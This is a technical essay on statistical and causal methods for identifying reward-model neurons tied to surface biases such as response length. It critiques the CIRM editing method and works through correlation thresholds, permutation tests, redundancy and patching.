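Kojima and colleagues adapted a method that kept only the highest-scoring neurons. They also kept the lowest-scoring ones, reasoning that a neuron that consistently switches off for a language is informative too. They tested this by fixing the selected neurons at their median values for the target language while the model wrote text without a prompt, and counting how often the text was in that language. For one BLOOM model, the average over six languages was 12.3% with no intervention. It rose to 55.0% with the top 1,000 neurons fixed, 59.5% with the bottom 1,000, and 92.7% with both. For Chinese, fixing only the top neurons gave 1%, while fixing only the bottom neurons gave 89%.

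This is good evidence for keeping both ends of the ranking when looking for languages. CIRM applies the same rule to length and style, though no comparable test of each end separately has been published for them. Kojima and colleagues used the median over texts in the target language to induce output in that language, whereas CIRM uses the median over the whole selection set for the opposite purpose, to hold a signal constant.

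Average precision has an awkward scale for this purpose. With 500 positive texts out of 3,000, a random neuron scores about 0.17, a perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron that ranks every positive text last still scores about 0.09. Scores at the two ends are therefore hard to compare. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* criticises the method for leaving it unclear how many neurons to take from each end, and uses the correlation ratio instead, which gives every neuron one measure of strength regardless of direction. In its usual squared form,

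η² = (variation between the groups' average activations) / (total variation),

with each group weighted by its size. Spearman correlation avoids the problem more simply, since −0.8 is exactly as strong as 0.8.

The correlation ratio can also find neurons that respond to medium-length answers, if we sort responses into length groups and compute η² across them. For the neuron above with a rho of 0.03, dividing the six responses into short, medium and long pairs gives an η² of 0.83. Six responses are far too few for a real test. Also, because η² is never negative, it tends to come out above zero even for unrelated neurons. Comparing it with the values from shuffled labels shows how much of it is chance.

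For labels with several unordered categories, such as chat, safety and reasoning prompts, *Language Arithmetics* uses an entropy score from earlier work. It measures how often a neuron activates in each category, divides these rates by their sum to get shares p, and computes −Σ p log p. A low value means the neuron activates mostly in one or two categories. The score ignores the order of categories, so it would lose information if applied to length, but it can help to identify neurons that correlate with length only because they respond to one type of prompt.

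### Correlating differences within pairs

To score a neuron on pairs of responses to the same prompt, we take the differences in activation z and length L between responses a and b,

Δz = z(a) − z(b) and ΔL = L(a) − L(b),

and compute the Spearman correlation between Δz and ΔL over all pairs.

The order of subtraction affects the correlation. If we always subtract the shorter response from the longer, every ΔL is positive, and the correlation measures whether a larger difference in length goes with a larger difference in activation. A neuron that rises by 0.5 whenever the answer is longer, by any amount, would have a constant Δz and so no defined correlation, even though it detects the longer answer every time. Subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one avoids this but makes Δz depend on the preference label, because a neuron's average response to quality then shifts Δz in the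 same direction for every pair.

A simple solution is to enter each pair twice, once in each order. The neuron that always rises by 0.5 then gets a rho of about 0.87 when the length differences are all distinct. The duplicated rows add no information, so any uncertainty estimate should use the number of original pairs. When every rewrite in a set of controlled pairs adds roughly the same amount of text, the share of pairs in which the neuron's activation is higher for the longer version is easier to interpret than a correlation.

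### Partial correlation

Partial correlation can help to tell a length neuron from one that responds to paragraph breaks. It estimates how much of a link remains after allowing for another measured attribute. For a neuron N, length L and paragraph count P,

r(N, L given P) = (r(N,L) − r(N,P) r(L,P)) / √((1 − r(N,P)²)(1 − r(L,P)²)).

To use it with Spearman correlations, we put the three rank correlations into the same formula.

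Suppose a neuron has a correlation of 0.60 with length and 0.75 with paragraph count, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. The neuron's partial correlation with length, controlling for paragraph count, is zero because the numerator is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0. Its partial correlation with paragraph count, controlling for length, is (0.75 − 0.60 × 0.80) / 0.48 = 0.56. A search for length neurons could easily have selected this neuron because of its 0.60 correlation with length, but it looks much more like a paragraph neuron.

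Partial correlation becomes unstable when the attributes are closely related. If the neuron's correlation with length were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the partial correlation would rise from zero to 0.13. With a few hundred responses, sampling error alone can produce a shift of that size. Errors in the labels also distort the partial correlation. If blank lines inside code inflate the paragraph count, controlling for that count removes only part of the influence of real paragraphs, and some of the remainder appears as a correlation with length.

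A partial correlation of zero also doesn't prove that making an answer longer would leave the neuron's activation unchanged. Writers usually start new paragraphs as an answer grows, so length may affect the neuron through the paragraph breaks. The partial correlation removes this indirect effect along with any coincidental association. That is useful if we want to know what the neuron responds to directly, but not if we want to know everything that would change in the network when a chatbot's answers get longer. Rewriting responses answers that second question more directly.

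### Sparse probes

All the scores so far treat each neuron by itself. A probe considers them together, by training a small model to predict the attribute from all the activations at once. For length, this can be a linear regression with a penalty on its weights w:

minimise Σ(L − w·z − b)² + λ Σ|w|,

where z is the vector of a response's activations, b is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty on absolute weights, known as L1, pushes most of them to exactly zero, so only a few neurons remain. Sajjad and colleagues describe two alternatives. L2 penalises squared weights and tends to spread weight over groups of related neurons, while elastic net combines the two.

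A probe can find neurons that are informative only in combination, which scoring neurons one at a time cannot do. For example, if one neuron follows the total token count and another follows the prompt length, their difference gives the response length, although neither may correlate strongly with response length by itself.

With 1,000 responses and over two million neurons, a regression with a weak penalty can fit the labels perfectly by chance, so its accuracy means little unless we measure it on held-out prompts. Sajjad and colleagues recommend control tasks, in which we train the same probe on meaningless labels to see how much it can memorise. They also note that neuron variance differs greatly between layers, which distorts the weights unless we first scale every neuron to the same variance.

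If a gate coordinate and the corresponding output of the nonlinear function carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty also tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample may reverse the choice. A neuron with a weight of zero may therefore correlate with length as strongly as one that the probe kept. Correlations are better for making the initial list, and a probe trained only on those neurons can then show how many of them add information that the others lack.

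## Choosing which neurons to keep

After computing each neuron's correlation with the attribute, we need a rule for choosing candidates from more than a million neurons. CIRM ranks the neurons by correlation and keeps a fixed number from each end. This rule returns candidates even when all the correlations are due to chance, so we need separate evidence that the candidates' correlations are not.

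### The top and bottom k

In top-and-bottom-k selection, we sort the neurons by rho and keep the k highest and the k lowest, 2k in total. Keeping only positive correlations would miss neurons that have a negative correlation but still raise the score of long responses. This can happen when a neuron's activation falls as responses get longer and a later layer multiplies it by a negative weight, so longer responses increase that layer's output.

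The language experiments by Kojima and colleagues support keeping neurons from both ends of the ranking, but using both ends meant fixing 2,000 neurons instead of 1,000, so some of the gain may come from the larger number. Adding the second end also didn't always help. In the smallest version of XGLM, a multilingual language model, adding it to the top 1,000 lowered the share of texts in Chinese from 82% to 79%. A fairer test would compare 2,000 neurons from one end with 1,000 from each.

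Taking equal numbers from each end can also be arbitrary. If the 500th highest rho is 0.60 and the 500th lowest is −0.30, the rule with k = 500 keeps a neuron at −0.31 and drops one at 0.59. Ranking by absolute value and keeping the first 2k neurons avoids this. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* similarly uses one score for both directions.

A more serious problem is that the rule returns 2k neurons whether or not any of them is related to the attribute. If we replaced the response lengths with random numbers, it would still return 10,000 neurons at k = 5,000. A threshold such as |rho| > 0.3 can return nothing, in which case we would know that the search had failed. It may also return hundreds of thousands of neurons for an attribute as widely represented as length. In that case, the neurons just below a top-k cutoff are almost as strongly correlated as those just above it. It makes sense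 to apply a threshold first, then a rank cutoff to keep the list manageable.

### How high rho gets by chance

If a neuron is unrelated to the attribute, its rho over n independent responses averages zero, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 1). For 500 responses, this is about 0.045. A single unrelated neuron would rarely have a rho above 0.1, but GRM has 1,246,976 neurons. If all of them were unrelated to the attribute, about 62,000 would still pass at the usual 5% significance level (|rho| above 0.088).

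The largest of N independent chance values lies somewhat below √(2 ln N) standard errors. For GRM, that expression gives 5.3, and a more exact calculation gives 4.9, so the largest rho we should expect from noise is about 0.22. We can also calculate where CIRM's cutoffs would fall if no neuron in GRM were related to the attribute:

| k | Lowest rho among the top k, from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 |
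| 500 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 |

Noise alone would produce a list of 50 neurons that all have correlations of 0.18 or more, so such a list is less convincing than it might look. We can't compare the neurons Shinoda and colleagues selected with this noise level because they don't publish those neurons' correlations.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For GRM, 0.05 / 1,246,976 is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a |rho| of about 0.25. With this threshold, the probability of selecting even one unrelated neuron is at most 5%. Searching for all five attributes at once raises the threshold only to 0.26.

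The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest i for which

p_i ≤ 0.05 × i / N,

and keep the first i neurons. If the tests are independent, this limits the expected share of unrelated neurons among those selected to 5%. If 10,000 neurons passed, the cutoff would be at |rho| of about 0.16, and we should expect up to 500 of them to be unrelated. That may be acceptable for a first list, but it is too many if we plan to interpret individual neurons.

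These calculations depend on assumptions that don't quite hold. If CIRM's correlations include both responses from each instance, the largest chance value is probably between 0.16, the figure for 1,000 independent responses, and 0.22. Many neurons also nearly duplicate each other, but this has a small effect, because even 100,000 independent neurons would give a largest chance value of about 0.20.

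Bold text is harder because its many tied labels probably limit rho to about 0.27, so a neuron would have to rank the responses almost perfectly to reach the 0.25 threshold. Collecting four times as many responses would halve the threshold, but adding responses with bold text would help more because it would also raise the maximum rho.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test replaces these assumptions with a direct measurement of what chance produces in the data at hand:

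1. Compute rho for every neuron and note the largest absolute value.
2. Shuffle the attribute labels among the responses, leaving the activations where they are.
3. Recompute rho for every neuron and record the largest absolute value again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and use the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as the threshold.

The shuffled data has the same tied labels and duplicated neurons as the real data, so the threshold accounts for both. Shuffling reuses the stored activations, so it doesn't require running the reward model again.

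*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value for this kind of test. If B is the number of shuffles, T_obs is the result on the real data, and T_b is the result of shuffle b, then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

The added 1s keep the test valid for any number of shuffles B. B only limits how small p can be. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

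If the selection set has two responses per prompt, shuffling the labels individually makes the threshold too low, because it treats responses to the same prompt as independent. We can instead move each prompt's two labels together to another prompt. Alternatively, we can correlate the differences in activation and length within each pair, and randomly swap the pair's labels. This tests whether the neuron's activation varies with length when the prompt stays the same.

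Passing the test makes noise an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out confounding. A shuffle breaks the link between length and everything that goes with it in the data, including paragraph breaks, errors and the type of prompt. A neuron that detects refusals, which are usually short, would therefore pass easily. Shuffling labels only within each category of prompt would remove that confounder, since a refusal would mostly get its new label from another response to a dangerous request. We can also shuffle within narrow bands of paragraph count, but this method only works for attributes we have measured.

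### Comparing with a random network

The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces the mistake using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected).

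A correction would remove those correlations, but it wouldn't fix a problem found in a second experiment. Linear probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than chance. However, no layer gave significantly better predictions than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. Random layers preserve a lot of information about which words are in the input, and this was enough for the probes to predict sentiment.

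The same could happen with length or paragraph breaks. Attention in a random network still mixes information from all earlier tokens, so some neurons at the last token may vary with the number of tokens or the share that are line breaks. Running the search on randomly initialised copies of the reward model would show how much of a correlation comes from the architecture and how much from training. But it wouldn't show which neurons are harmless, because the later layers of a trained model may have learned to use a signal that random weights would also provide.

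### How CIRM chose k

Shinoda and colleagues considered seven values of k for each attribute: 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000. With five attributes, this gives 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. They tried 100, or 0.6% of them, using a method called the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It divides the combinations tried so far into a better and a worse group, then proposes new ones that resemble the better group and differ from the worse one. These are the values they chose:

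| Attribute | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,000 | 500 |
| Paragraphs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Overlap | 500 | 100 |
| Exclamation marks | 200 | 50 |
| Bold text | 50 | 200 |
| **Sum** | **10,750** | **950** |

The published shares of edited neurons, 1.7% for GRM and 0.085% for FsfairX, come from doubling these sums, so they are upper limits. Each model's longest list gives a lower limit of 10,000 neurons (0.8%) for GRM and 1,000 (0.045%) for FsfairX.

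Several of the chosen values are at the ends of the range. GRM's values for length and paragraphs are the largest available, so a larger k might have done better. The range doesn't include zero, so the search could not leave an attribute out. The values at the low end, GRM's 50 for bold text and FsfairX's 50 for exclamation marks, may mean that these edits helped a little, or that it would have been better not to make them.

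The larger concern is overfitting to the 500 instances, which CIRM used at every stage. The correlations don't use the preference labels, so the choice of neurons doesn't directly fit the benchmark's answers, but the choice of k probably does. The paper doesn't specify what the search maximised, but accuracy is most likely, since the instances come with preference labels.

A rough calculation shows how much choosing the best of 100 trials could overfit. Suppose an edit reverses the reward model's choice on 20 of the 500 pairs, and each reversal is equally likely to be right or wrong. The net change has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 pairs, which is 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The best of 100 independent trials would appear to gain more than two points, even if no edit helped. CIRM's trials are not independent, because many share most of their neurons, so the real effect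 should be smaller. But the gain in overall accuracy on the test pairs was under 0.2 points for both models, so even mild overfitting could have determined which combination was chosen.

Tuning for accuracy can also favor the wrong edits. RewardBench's preferred responses are more often the shorter ones, so an edit that lowers the reward for length can raise accuracy even if it overcorrects. The preferred responses also tend to have more bold text, which makes removing a bias towards bold text look unhelpful. But few pairs differ in bold text, so the choice of k for that bias must depend mainly on how the edit affects the other pairs.

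It is better to use separate prompts for computing correlations, choosing k and testing. k could then be chosen to minimise the score difference within controlled pairs while keeping accuracy above a fixed level. Plotting the effect against k is also more informative than reporting only the best value. When Kojima and colleagues did this for language neurons, the target language became more common until they were fixing roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons at each end. Beyond that, the text deteriorated and eventually the sentences collapsed. A steady fall in a reward model's length bias as k increased, followed by a plateau, would be better evidence than a reduction at only one value of k.

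Choosing k is still much simpler than choosing the best set of neurons. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding a group of neurons by ablation would require testing every combination, which is not feasible, so researchers use approximations. One approximation is to cluster neurons that correlate with each other before ablating them. Clustering would also help top-k selection, because keeping one neuron from each cluster prevents near duplicates from filling the list.

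### Would another sample give the same neurons?

The simplest stability check is to split the prompts randomly in half, run the search on each half, and count the neurons that appear in both lists. Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from GRM would share fewer than one neuron on average, so an overlap well above chance is easy to reach and is weak evidence of stability by itself.

A small overlap doesn't prove that the neurons are noise, either. If 100,000 neurons all had a true rho of 0.5, sampling error would determine which ranked highest in a sample of 250 responses. If those errors were independent, the two halves' top 500 would share only two or three neurons, even though every neuron on both lists correlates with length.

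We should therefore also take the neurons selected in one half and compute their correlations in the other. In this example, they would all have a rho above 0.6 in the first half and average 0.5 in the second. Neurons selected from pure noise would average about zero in the second half.

A bootstrap gives a stability score for each neuron. We draw as many prompts as the selection set contains, with replacement, and run the selection again. After a few hundred repeats, we can keep the neurons that were selected in, say, 80% of them. It's important to repeat the selection itself, because another sample might lead to a different set of neurons. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, resampled their validation data 1,000 times to measure the uncertainty in a probe's accuracy, which only tells us how well a given set predicts the target.

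Xu and colleagues compared selections across datasets when looking for "value neurons", which predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. They trained a probe on one layer and kept the coordinates with the largest weights as value neurons. They did this for two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, then measured the overlap between each pair of selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was above chance for every pair, and rose sharply as they kept fewer neurons. It was also above chance for two models trained from the same base model.

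This is encouraging for neuron searches in general, but a stable selection may not be specific to the attribute. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. A selection method that favors such coordinates can return the same ones for every dataset and attribute. To check for this, they trained a second probe on an unrelated task, predicting the next token. Its top 1% of neurons had an overlap of 0.7% with the value neurons, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. Spearman correlation is less prone to this problem because it ignores the size of the activations, but comparing the neuron lists for different attributes is still useful.

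The overlap between two lists of neurons should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Kojima and colleagues describe the overlap between their language neurons as slight, at less than 5% for every pair of languages. In the smallest XGLM model, they selected 2,000 of 221,184 neurons for each language, so two random lists would share about 18. French and Chinese shared 93, which is under 5% but about five times the number expected by chance.

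Shinoda and colleagues don't report the overlap between their five lists. It would be most informative for length and paragraphs in GRM, where each list has 10,000 neurons and two random lists of that size would share about 80. If these two lists shared several thousand, CIRM would be making largely the same edit for both biases.

### Where CIRM's candidates are

Shinoda and colleagues mapped the 500 highest and 500 lowest neurons for each attribute. In both reward models, most were in the early layers. They conclude that the models pick up these surface features through shallow processing. However, early neurons may also correlate with length without affecting the score. The exception was in FsfairX, where the neurons for overlap with the prompt were not concentrated in the early layers. They suggest that this is because FsfairX's training data included a summarisation dataset, where good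 responses repeat words from the prompt.

The maps don't show exactly the neurons that CIRM edits. For length in GRM, they cover 1,000 of the 10,000 edited neurons, so the other 9,000 could be distributed differently. For bold text in GRM, they cover 1,000 neurons, but CIRM edits only 100.

Within the layers, most length neurons were in the query projections, while neurons for the other attributes were often in the up and gate projections. These parts of the network differ greatly in size, so we need to compare each one's share of the candidates with its share of all neurons. Using the reconstructed neuron counts:

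| Module | Share of all neurons, FsfairX | Share of all neurons, GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Query projections | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Gate and up projections | 41.2% | 38.5% |

If more than half of the length neurons are in the query projections, they are at least eight times as common there as chance would predict in FsfairX, and nearly 12 times as common in GRM. The result for the other attributes is much weaker, because a random selection would also put about 40% of its neurons in the gate and up projections, or about two-thirds if we counted only the outputs of projections.

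Shinoda and colleagues explain the length result by noting that only the last token's query can attend to the whole text. But the query projection acts on the last token's vector before that layer's attention adds information from other tokens, so its output can contain only information from earlier layers. The same is true of the key and value projections, so the explanation doesn't account for why length neurons would be concentrated in the queries.

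They also suggest that the up and gate projections capture superficial cues in individual tokens. But the last token is usually the same marker in every response, so any information there about bold text or exclamation marks must have come from earlier positions. Recording the same neurons at the double asterisks and exclamation marks would show whether they detect these tokens directly.

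## Why a correlated neuron may not carry the bias

CIRM justifies editing its candidate neurons with a causal diagram. Shinoda and colleagues draw one arrow from the response to the selected neurons, one from those neurons to the reward, and one directly from the response to the reward. They treat the effect through the neurons as bias and the direct effect as content. A high correlation with length supports only the arrow from the response to the neurons. It also doesn't establish which property of the response the neurons respond to, because the diagram treats the response as a single variable. The same arrows would fit neurons that respond to factual errors, and editing those neurons would remove something the reward model needs.

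### Five explanations for one correlation

A neuron can correlate strongly with length for at least five reasons. In the diagrams below, → means "changes" and ↔ means "tends to vary with".

| Type of neuron | Diagram | Result of fixing its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | length → neuron → reward | Length affects the reward less |
| Unused | length → neuron; length → other neurons → reward | No change |
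| Tracks something else | length ↔ errors → neuron → reward | Errors affect the reward less |
| Redundant | length → neuron → reward; length → copies → reward | Some or all of the length effect remains |
| Mixed | length → neuron → reward; useful detail → neuron | Length and detail both affect the reward less |

Any reward model could plausibly have neurons that correlate with length but don't affect the reward. The language model it starts from has learned to predict when an answer will end, so it may already have neurons that track length. Training on comparisons needn't remove them, even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

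A neuron can correlate with length while tracking something else, because errors, paragraph breaks and the type of prompt all vary with length in the labelled data. Mixed neurons are harder to deal with. A single neuron in a language model often activates for several unrelated kinds of text, and no choice of responses can separate two signals combined in one activation value.

All five types can have the same rho, so a ranking by correlation can't tell them apart.

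### A toy model

Suppose a reward model has three neurons, n1, n2 and n3, which all equal the length of the response in hundreds of words. It computes

r = Q + 0.3 max(n2, n3),

where Q is the quality of the response. The neuron n1 has no effect on the reward. Each neuron has a rho of 1 with length, and if n2 and n3 were slightly noisy, n1 would rank first by itself.

Take five responses of equal quality (Q = 0) with 100 to 500 words. The median activation of each neuron is 3.

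| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| n1 fixed at 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| n2 fixed at 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| n2 and n3 fixed at 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Fixing n1 changes nothing. Fixing n2 removes the length effect among the shorter responses, but the 500-word response still beats the 400-word one by 0.3 points, as before. n2 would therefore seem irrelevant in an experiment that used only long responses, and would seem to carry the whole bias in one that used only short responses.

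The result also depends on the value we fix n2 at. If we fix it at 0, the other neuron always supplies the maximum, so the rewards don't change. If we fix it at 5, every response gets a reward of 1.5 and the length effect disappears.

Real networks may combine copies in other ways. If the reward were Q + 0.15 n2 + 0.15 n3, fixing one neuron would halve the length effect. If it were Q + 0.5 n2 − 0.2 n3, the overall effect of length would still be 0.3 points per hundred words, but fixing n3 would raise it to 0.5. In that case n3 would be a mediator that works against the bias, but a correlation-based search would select it as readily as n2.

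CIRM fixes many neurons at once, so it is more likely to fix every copy of a signal. For length in GRM, it fixes 10,000 neurons, but if 100,000 carry the signal, at least 90,000 copies remain. Larger groups also include more mixed neurons. Suppose the reward is Q + 0.3 n4, where n4 is the length in hundreds of words plus the number of useful facts. If two 300-word answers have the same Q but contain zero and two useful facts, n4 adds 0.9 to the first score and 1.5 to the second. Fixing n4 makes the scores equal, so the reward no longer reflects which answer is more useful. A test that varied only length would show that the bias was completely removed but would not detect this loss.

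Neuroscientists face the same problem when they try to work out which neurons in a brain produce a behavior. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, give a formula for the effect of a neuron when a stimulus can influence behavior only through it. With length as the stimulus and the reward as the behavior, it becomes

effect of neuron n on the reward = Cov(length, r) / Cov(length, n).

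In the toy model, the formula gives 0.3 for n1, whose true effect is zero, because length affects the reward by another route. Jones and Kording point out that brain researchers usually record only a tiny proportion of the neurons, so they can't rule out other routes. In a reward model we can record every neuron, but when several have identical activations, we can't tell from the recordings which of them affect the reward. To find out, we have to change one and leave the others alone.

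Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable: the neuron correlates with both the stimulus and the behavior (correlation); the behavior disappears when the neuron is inactive (necessity); activating the neuron produces the behavior (sufficiency); and the same activity doesn't occur in parallel pathways (exclusion). The neuron n2 meets the correlation condition, and it meets the sufficiency condition because raising it to 5 on the 100-word response raises the reward from 0.3 to 1.5. It fails necessity and exclusion because of n3. The neuron n1 meets only the correlation condition.

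### Information that survives removal

The best-known example of a neuron that looked important and turned out to be dispensable is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained an LSTM on about 86 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a sentiment classifier needs this neuron. They used the LSTM's final cell state as the input to a logistic regression, and trained it with all the neurons, without the sentiment neuron, and with the sentiment neuron alone. These were the accuracies on four sets of reviews:

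| Neurons used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The sentiment neuron did well by itself, but removing it never lowered performance by more than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron.

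Donnelly and Roegiest's result is good evidence that many neurons carried information about sentiment. It is weaker evidence about what a finished network would do without the neuron, because they retrained the classifier each time, so it could put more weight on the remaining neurons. A reward model's later layers can't adjust in this way when we fix a neuron's value.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to identify parts of speech from the neurons of an English translation network, then ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. The classifier was 93.5% accurate with all the neurons. When they kept only the top 10% of neurons and left the classifier unchanged, accuracy fell to 69.8%, but retraining it on those neurons raised accuracy to 89.1%. With only the bottom 10%, accuracy was 15.8% before retraining and 80.6%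 after. Information can therefore remain in a network in a form that the existing weights don't use, so a probe that still predicts length after we fix the candidate neurons' activations doesn't prove that length still affects the reward.

Donnelly and Roegiest found another problem that matters for CIRM, which records activations at the last token. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the test examples, accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier based on averages over the whole text still scored 89.13%. If long answers tend to end differently from short ones, for example with a summary or an offer of further help, a neuron that responds to the ending could look like a length neuron. A transformer's last position may be less sensitive to the ending than an LSTM's final state, because it can attend directly to earlier text.

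Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret experiments that remove one neuron at a time, as Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020). They avoided the problem by changing how image classifiers learn. For each neuron, they measured

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class of images that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. They then added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, by more than two percentage points. In a second network, ResNet20, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around two points. Encouraging selectivity made all the networks less accurate.

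These networks could classify images without highly selective neurons. But the experiment doesn't show whether a network that has learned selective neurons uses them. A reward model could depend on its length neurons even if it could have learned to score answers without them.

A companion paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), reviews experiments that remove neurons from trained networks. In work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, removing single neurons suggested that selective neurons were no more important than others, while removing many together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Redundancy would explain the difference. The paper also proposes a stricter test of whether single neurons matter: removing a neuron should do more damage the more selective it is. For a reward model, fixing neurons with a |rho| of 0.8 should reduce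 the length effect more than fixing the same number with a |rho| of 0.4. If it doesn't, correlation is a poor guide to which neurons carry the bias.

However, removing more neurons doesn't always have a larger effect. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) tested RoBERTa, a language model, after it had been fine-tuned to recognise emotions. For a sentence about an enjoyable podcast, intervening on one neuron changed the predicted sentiment, but intervening on that neuron and two others together did not. The result comes from a single sentence, but it illustrates why we can't predict the effect of a group by adding up the effects of its members.

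### How length could leak into the early layers

Most of CIRM's candidate neurons are in the early layers, which Shinoda and colleagues take as a sign that reward models detect length through shallow processing. Many early neurons may instead correlate with length as a by-product of how attention works.

An attention head's output at the last token is a weighted average of the values from all the positions, and the weights add up to 1. Every extra token therefore takes some weight away from the others. Suppose a head gives the first token, which is usually the same start marker in every input, 100 times as much raw weight as any other token. In a text of T tokens, the first token's share of the average is

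100 / (T + 99).

The first token then gets an attention weight of 0.50 in a text of 100 tokens, 0.17 in one of 500 and 0.09 in one of 1,000. If some coordinate of the value vector is 1 for the first token and averages 0 for the others, the head's output on that coordinate falls steadily as the text gets longer, even though no part of the network has learned to count tokens. The output projection then spreads this signal across the running sum, where neurons in later layers can use it.

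The effect depends on the head favoring a fixed token. If the other tokens' values are independent with a standard deviation of 1, they add random variation of about 0.05 at 100 tokens and 0.03 at 1,000, which is small compared with the fall in the first token's share from 0.50 to 0.09. If the head gave every token the same weight, that share would fall only from 0.01 to 0.001, and the random variation would hide the change. Values in real text are not independent, so the variation is probably larger than this calculation suggests.

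This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is indirect. The *LARFT* study recovered response length from the shallow layers of text-generating transformers. We would expect this if length leaks in early, but also if those layers had learned to measure length. The position neurons found in recurrent networks aren't evidence for leakage through attention, because recurrent networks build up their state one token at a time. Sajjad and colleagues describe one from 2015 that activates positively at the start of a sentence, is neutral in the middle, and activates negatively at the end. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar neuron in their translation network, with the signs reversed.

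Donnelly and Roegiest replaced an LSTM's final state with an average over all positions. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 88.03% on SST's short reviews but rose slightly, from 92.28% to 92.82%, on IMDB's reviews, which are about ten times longer. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that short reviews don't contain enough tokens for the average to stabilize. That fits the idea that an average varies less as length grows, but they measured only accuracy and didn't check whether the averages carried information about length.

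A direct test would be to add 200 tokens to the prompt in some inputs and to the response in others. If leakage explains a neuron's correlation, both changes should move its activation by similar amounts, because the average covers the whole text. The amounts could differ somewhat because Llama and Gemma models also adjust the match between queries and keys according to how far apart two tokens are. If a neuron specifically measures response length, its activation should change only when the response gets longer.

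Even if leakage turns out to be common, the neurons that correlate with length because of it could still affect the reward. If annotators preferred longer answers, a reward model could easily learn to use a length signal that is already present in its first few layers. Leakage would explain why so many neurons correlate with length, but not which of them affect the reward.

### Contribution to the score

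It might seem possible to skip the intervention by calculating how much each part of the network adds to the reward. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software that does this. The vector that enters the reward head is a running sum, so we can multiply each block's output by the head's weights w and write the reward as

r = w·(initial token vector) + Σ w·(output of each block) + b,

where all the vectors are at the last token and b is a constant. The term for a block is its attribution. The final normalisation step rescales the sum, and Nadaf treats it as part of w.

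Unlike correlation with an attribute, attribution measures what a block adds directly to the score of one response, and it uses no labels. In the toy model, n1 correlates perfectly with length but has zero attribution. A block that detects harmful content could have a very large attribution and no relation to length.

Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two reward models with eight billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM. Patching is an intervention. It runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one block's output with its output for the rejected response, and measures the change in the score. Each model has 32 layers with two blocks each, which gives 64 blocks to rank by attribution and by patching effect, ignoring signs. Nadaf used one pair of responses for each of three qualities:

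| Quality | rho, Skywork | rho, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

These numbers would be close to 1 if attribution predicted the effect of an intervention. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the three largest attributions were in the last three feed-forward blocks, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The three largest patching effects were in the first two layers, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points, and patching the late blocks had almost no effect.

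Nadaf's explanation is that other paths compensate for a change to a late block but can't for a change to an early one. This can't be right for the last feed-forward block, because only the normalisation step and the reward head come after it. Apart from the effect of normalisation, patching that block should change the score by exactly the difference between the block's contributions to the two responses' scores. The block could have a large attribution but a small patching effect if it added about the same amount to both scores. Patching would also appear to have no effect if the replacement missed the last token, which could happen when the two responses have different lengths.

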